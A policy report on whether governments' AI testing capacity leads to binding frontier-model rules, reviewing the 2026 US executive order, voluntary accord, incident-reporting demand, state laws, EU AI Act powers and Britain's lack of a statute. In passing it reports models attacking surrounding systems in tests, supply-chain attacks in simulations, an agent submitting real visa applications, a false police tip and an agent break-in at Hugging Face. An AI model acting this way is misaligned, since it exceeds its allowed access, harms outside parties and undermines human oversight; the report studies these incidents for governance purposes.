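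Government testers have also found behaviour that a developer's main tests did not reveal. OpenAI built traps to see whether models would try to attack the surrounding systems when they could not solve a task. Sol tried in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. On September 28, 25 days after Astra's release, the UK institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in the institute's simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the system card described similar findings from independent evaluations, but that the launch announcement left them out.

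There is much less evidence that tests have changed whether or when a company releases a model. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but attributed this to its own risk assessment. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on LessWrong, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that Astra had gone through the standard testing process with the government, which did not ask for any changes. The commentary expresses doubt that the officials in charge of the testing understood what was going on. But a government might also ask for nothing because the developer had already dealt with its concerns.

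The US government has had some influence on who can use a model's most dangerous abilities. Qiaeru reports that the government helped write the access programme for the biology capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. It is unclear whether the government's test results prompted this.

### Dependence for skill and for access

A government may need outsiders to design a test, run it or interpret the results, and it may need a developer's permission to examine the model. In 2023 Britain depended on others for both skill and access. By spring 2024 its institute had around 30 technical researchers, but some developers were still not giving them access to their models.

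Later that year, the US institute was in nearly the opposite position, with agreements with two leading developers but a small staff. It found much of the expertise it needed elsewhere in government. For its tests of o1, it borrowed cyber experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and biologists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security. It ran its cyber tests with Inspect, a free testing framework that the UK institute had built and published.

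Both institutes still rely partly on others for expertise. The UK institute worked with Irregular on test budgets, and OpenAI used the same firm to test Astra's cyber abilities. Developers also know best how to get good performance from their own models, as the trouble with o1's tools showed. But a government can reduce this kind of dependence by hiring, borrowing or paying for expertise, and both governments have done so.

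Those remedies work less well for access. Developers have more reason to give access to a skilled team, because it finds flaws they want to fix and may bring classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. This probably helps to explain why OpenAI gave the UK institute so much access in 2025. But the institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2026 and still could not finish its tests of Astra. With more staff, it might have run more tests in the time available, but it could not have required OpenAI to allow more time.

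Technical capacity only partly explains what governments can test. A government with enough experts and chips can test any open-weight model it likes, so access to these models can reasonably be counted as part of technical capacity. For closed models, a government that cannot persuade the developer to grant access needs legal authority to require it, so governments lack access partly because they lack that authority.

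## Voluntary and binding rules in 2026

The capacity explanation's fourth prediction is that governments will adopt binding rules once they can test models themselves. Britain and the United States both built testing teams after 2023, but by December 2026 neither had a national law requiring developers to hand over models for testing. The main binding rules came from the European Union and a few American states, which had fewer people able to test models.

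### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on June 2, 2026, more than a week after cancelling the release of another version. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the order was an attempt to strengthen the country's cyber defences after models such as Anthropic's Mythos had revealed serious weaknesses. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, sets out a process with four steps:

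1. Within 60 days, officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
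4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get early access partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

Developers can decline to take part. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offers two days still complies with the order. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify the risks. The UK institute had too little time with GPT-6 Astra to finish testing it as an agent. Only cyber abilities determine whether a model is covered, so the process would not cover a model that gave excellent advice on making pathogens but was poor at hacking.

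Biden's 2023 order required the largest developers to report their test results. Trump's order, as Axios noted, does not require companies to share anything about their latest models. The federal government therefore required less of developers in June 2026 than in late 2023, even though it had more people who could test a model.

A shortage of experts is a poor explanation for this change. In the same order, Trump told officials to expand a hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists, and his stated reason for keeping the rules light was that his administration would "refuse to stifle this innovation" with burdensome regulation. The order came with no new money, which left it unclear how agencies would pay for some of the work and could support the capacity explanation. But an administration that mainly wanted binding rules and lacked the staff for them would presumably have asked Congress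 for both the rules and the staff.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. Developers aware of this may not feel entirely free to decline a voluntary review.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already work for the defence department, have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. If the proposal is practical, the government could add testing capacity fairly quickly by contract, as Britain did in 2023.

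### The unpublished testing framework

Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework by August 3 and met the leading developers the next day (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026). The companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, but the administration did not plan to publish it, Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). It was still secret on September 9. Officials had not let the companies scan or photograph the final document, so the companies were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

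People familiar with the talks have described the framework's outline. It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security, but one source told Nolan that it does not clearly define either condition. Companies can submit a nearly finished model for a review of up to 30 days, during which the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and even the developer's own employees have limited use of it. Limiting employees' use improves on earlier arrangements, because a company could otherwise use a dangerous model internally while outsiders are still testing it.

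The definition of a covered model seems to be even vaguer than the scope clause of July 2023. One source told Axios that the government was basically telling companies, "you know what I mean". The 2023 text was at least public, and it named GPT-4 and four other models as a yardstick.

There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, and a foreign government could learn which abilities the NSA can detect. But the administration could publish the timetable, the agencies involved and a general definition of a covered model without revealing the tests. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has withheld a model it had agreed to submit.

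Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, including Chinese ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that particularly worry the US government. The government can still test these models, since it can download them on the day of their release. Some smaller developers worried that customers would come to prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook could not protect the public if only technology companies knew what was in it. Both objections could be fair, since companies may feel pressure to take part while the public cannot check whether they do.

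### The accord of September 29

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page set of voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work. An independent outside auditor should also assess them, and an independent committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

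| | White House commitments, July 2023 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | Seven companies | Six companies |
| Models covered | New models more powerful than the frontier of the time | Frontier models in training and in use |
| Outside scrutiny | Experts red-team the models | An auditor assesses the company's controls |
| Board oversight | None | An independent committee |
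| Public safety reports | One for each significant new model | Not among the four layers |
| Information for governments | Companies "work toward" sharing it | Not among the four layers |
| Relation to law | In effect until regulations replace it | It "may make sense" to turn it into law later |

The accord is better than the 2023 commitments at dealing with models that cause harm before release, as several had done that summer. Auditors who assess a company's controls may find weaknesses that a test of the finished model would miss. But the findings go to the company's own board, and the four layers do not require anyone to pass them on to officials or the public. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the July 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), companies were already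 taking some of these measures or had promised to.

Trump called the accord on AI standards "morally binding". The House speaker, Mike Johnson, described it as a statement of voluntary standards (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Duball reported that nobody had announced a mechanism for enforcing it, though Trump said he might appoint about ten people to watch over the industry.

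Trump also gave a reason that closely resembles the capacity explanation, telling reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they were so complex. This linked official inability to self-regulation more directly than any senior official had in 2023, but less convincingly, because the US institute had by then been testing leading models for two years and the NSA was preparing classified tests. If Trump thought the government knew too little, he could have asked for more testers, but the institute's budget stayed at $10 million.

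Other explanations fit the accord at least as well. Congressional elections were five weeks away, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The article also reports that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation gives critics reason to suspect industry influence, but it is not evidence that the money changed the accord's terms.

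The accord is harder to defend as a step toward legislation than the 2023 commitments were. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start", and the text leaves room for later legislation. But Biden asked Congress for binding rules when he announced the 2023 commitments. Duball reports that Trump, by contrast, continued to oppose federal legislation, and that Johnson considered an earlier set of congressional proposals obsolete.

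### The October demand for incident reports

Ten days after the accord, the administration told AI companies that reporting incidents was "not optional". Anthropic had just disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications on the State Department's public website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it. The department processed none of the applications. An Anthropic model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

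The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm (full statement in Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force warned that it would not tolerate delays, but it named no penalty and cited no statute. It mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, but a memorandum gives the government no power over companies that never signed one.

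The task force did not specify whether the duty to report immediately begins when an incident occurs or when the company discovers it. Anthropic discovered the visa applications in late September and told the State Department on October 8, at least eight days later. If the duty begins at discovery, Anthropic was probably late, though it may have needed some of that time to establish what had happened. If the duty begins when the incident occurs, Anthropic was up to five months late, and any company that fails to notice an incident will unknowingly be in breach.

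The task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of designing a reporting process. A day later, NIST (the US institute's parent agency), NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance for companies that train or test AI agents. All ten of its practices are voluntary, including "Notify Government", so the administration had described reporting to the government as both compulsory and voluntary within about a week.

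The guidance is technically useful. The US institute and its partners define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's security or human oversight. A model that follows a hacker's instructions does not meet the definition, because someone told it to misbehave. The guidance also encourages companies to report near misses, preserve evidence and investigate causes. Hoefer points out that a candid report could help plaintiffs or prosecutors establish what a company knew and when, which gives companies a reason to write less.

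So government experts could describe fairly precisely what a company should report, but they lacked a law that required the report. In September, Axios had noted that Congress had not passed such a law or defined what counted as an incident.

### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start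 of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

These laws resemble some of the 2023 White House pledges, with deadlines and penalties added. A state can enforce many of their requirements without testing a model. An official can check whether a framework is online and compare the date of an incident report with the date the company learned of the incident. In Illinois, private auditors will provide most of the expertise. This is close to Hadfield and Clark's proposal for private regulators, and it has the same difficulty of judging the auditors.

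Deadlines would have made the visa case easier to assess. Anthropic's report to the State Department would have missed a 72-hour deadline counted from the day of discovery, but might have met a 15-day one. An official would have needed Anthropic's records to establish the date of discovery, but no machine learning expertise.

But a deadline helps only if the law covers the incident. Axios reported that the state laws did not cover what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. As enacted in 2025, California's law treats a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Legislators with better technical advice might have foreseen agents that break into another company's computers without hurting anyone, so a lack of expertise may have weakened the law even though it did not stop the law from passing.

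People harmed by a model can also sue under older laws. Duball describes a class action in California that accuses OpenAI of violating a state law on computer access and fraud through the Hugging Face break-in. A court can hear such a case even if the state employs no AI testers, but only after the harm has happened.

The state laws may not last. The White House has proposed a national policy framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress adopted it without adding federal duties, companies would have fewer binding obligations, and no one's ability to test models would change.

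### The EU's powers since August 2026

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only on August 2, 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents from a developer, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For an evaluation, it can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

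The British and American institutes lack this power. It has limits, however. The AI Office can evaluate a model to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate large-scale risks, so the Act does not provide for routine government testing of every new model. Developers do not need the office's approval before a release, and those with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

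The EU AI Act places most of the routine work on developers. Those with the most powerful models must test and secure them and reduce their risks. They must also report serious incidents to regulators, as Axios noted. Officials can begin by checking what companies send them and save their own testing for doubtful cases.

The AI Office probably does not have enough staff to use all these powers widely. In July 2026, a month before enforcement began, it was still hiring people to monitor companies. Outside experts could help, as they did in Britain in 2023, and the EU's experts can work on a model even if its developer objects.

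It is unclear whether the AI Office had used its power to evaluate a model by December 2026, four months after gaining it. The power may affect companies even if the office rarely uses it, because developers have a reason to keep good test records if they know an official can demand them. But if the office never uses it, companies may treat the threat of an evaluation much as they treat a voluntary commitment.

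### Britain's missing statute

The UK institute still cannot compel developers to give it access, although it has the largest dedicated testing team described in this report. Ministers set it up in 2023 as a research body, not a regulator. The Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government had not passed such a law by December 2026.

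Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated in late November that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. Burnham's approach postpones the question of whether the institute should have legal powers until after a negotiation that Britain does not control.

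There are reasonable arguments for waiting to legislate. Most leading developers are American, and Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a company might delay a product there to avoid a demanding law. Developers have also voluntarily given the institute valuable access, including to versions of models without some safeguards, and might cooperate less if every request came with a legal threat. But Parliament could keep these voluntary arrangements and give the institute a power to use only when a developer refused access or left too little time for testing. That power would also strengthen the institute's position in negotiations.

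Companies have continued to make voluntary promises. The newest are the ten Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed in December 2026, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The drafter was the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that works on British-American relations, rather than the British government. The foundation wrote the principles after a meeting with King Charles in Scotland.

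### Testing the fourth prediction

The table sets each government's ability to test models against its power to require things of their developers.

| Government | Technical capacity in 2026 | Legal authority over frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Small institute, with specialists at the NSA and elsewhere | No statute requiring model tests or AI incident reports |
| California, New York, Illinois | Probably very little | Published frameworks and incident reports, with audits in Illinois from 2028 |
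| EU | AI Office still hiring | Documents, access to models, corrective measures and fines |
| UK | More than 100 technical staff | None to compel access |

This is nearly the opposite of what the fourth prediction implies. Britain built up its capacity and kept relying on voluntary access. The EU and the three states passed binding rules when they had few or no testers. The US federal government had a binding reporting rule when its capacity was small. It lost the rule when a new president took office, and then relied on voluntary arrangements while expanding its ability to test.

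The comparison covers only a few governments, and they differ in many ways besides capacity. Still, the British case is hard to dismiss, because Britain had most of the things governments lacked according to this explanation, but not assured access to closed models.

A defender of the original claim could argue that capacity reduces the need for a law, because a government with skilled testers may get enough access without one. OpenAI's work with the UK institute gives this argument some support. But if this argument is right, governments sometimes choose voluntary arrangements because they have capacity, which is nearly the reverse of the original claim.

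The other possible defence is that the prediction has not had enough time to come true. By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. The third is a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act.

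Some developers also no longer argue that government knows too little to act. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) credits the federal government with classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that no private company could match. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and argues that governments "need not build this capacity from scratch" because they can draw on what the industry has already developed.

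If Congress passes one of these bills, binding rules in the United States will have followed growth in the government's technical capacity, as the capacity explanation predicts. But it will be hard to tell whether that capacity led to the rules, because the bills also follow a summer in which companies' own models broke into other organisations' systems. Those break-ins would have given Congress a reason to legislate even if the government had hired no testers.
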